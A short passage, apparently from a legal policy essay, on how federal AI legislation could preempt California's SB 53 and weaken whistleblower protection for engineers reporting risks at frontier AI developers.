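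A federal duty could also reduce workers' existing protection by overriding state law. The senators' proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that a separate federal draft, which contains its own whistleblower protections, could override three state laws on frontier developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A California engineer could then report a breach of the federal duty under section 1102.5, which covers federal statutes, but she might lose protection for reporting that her company had broken its framework. If Congress also overrode SB 53's danger clause without replacing it, she would no longer be protected for reporting a danger that broke no law. She would have to persuade a court that she had reasonable cause to think the company careless.
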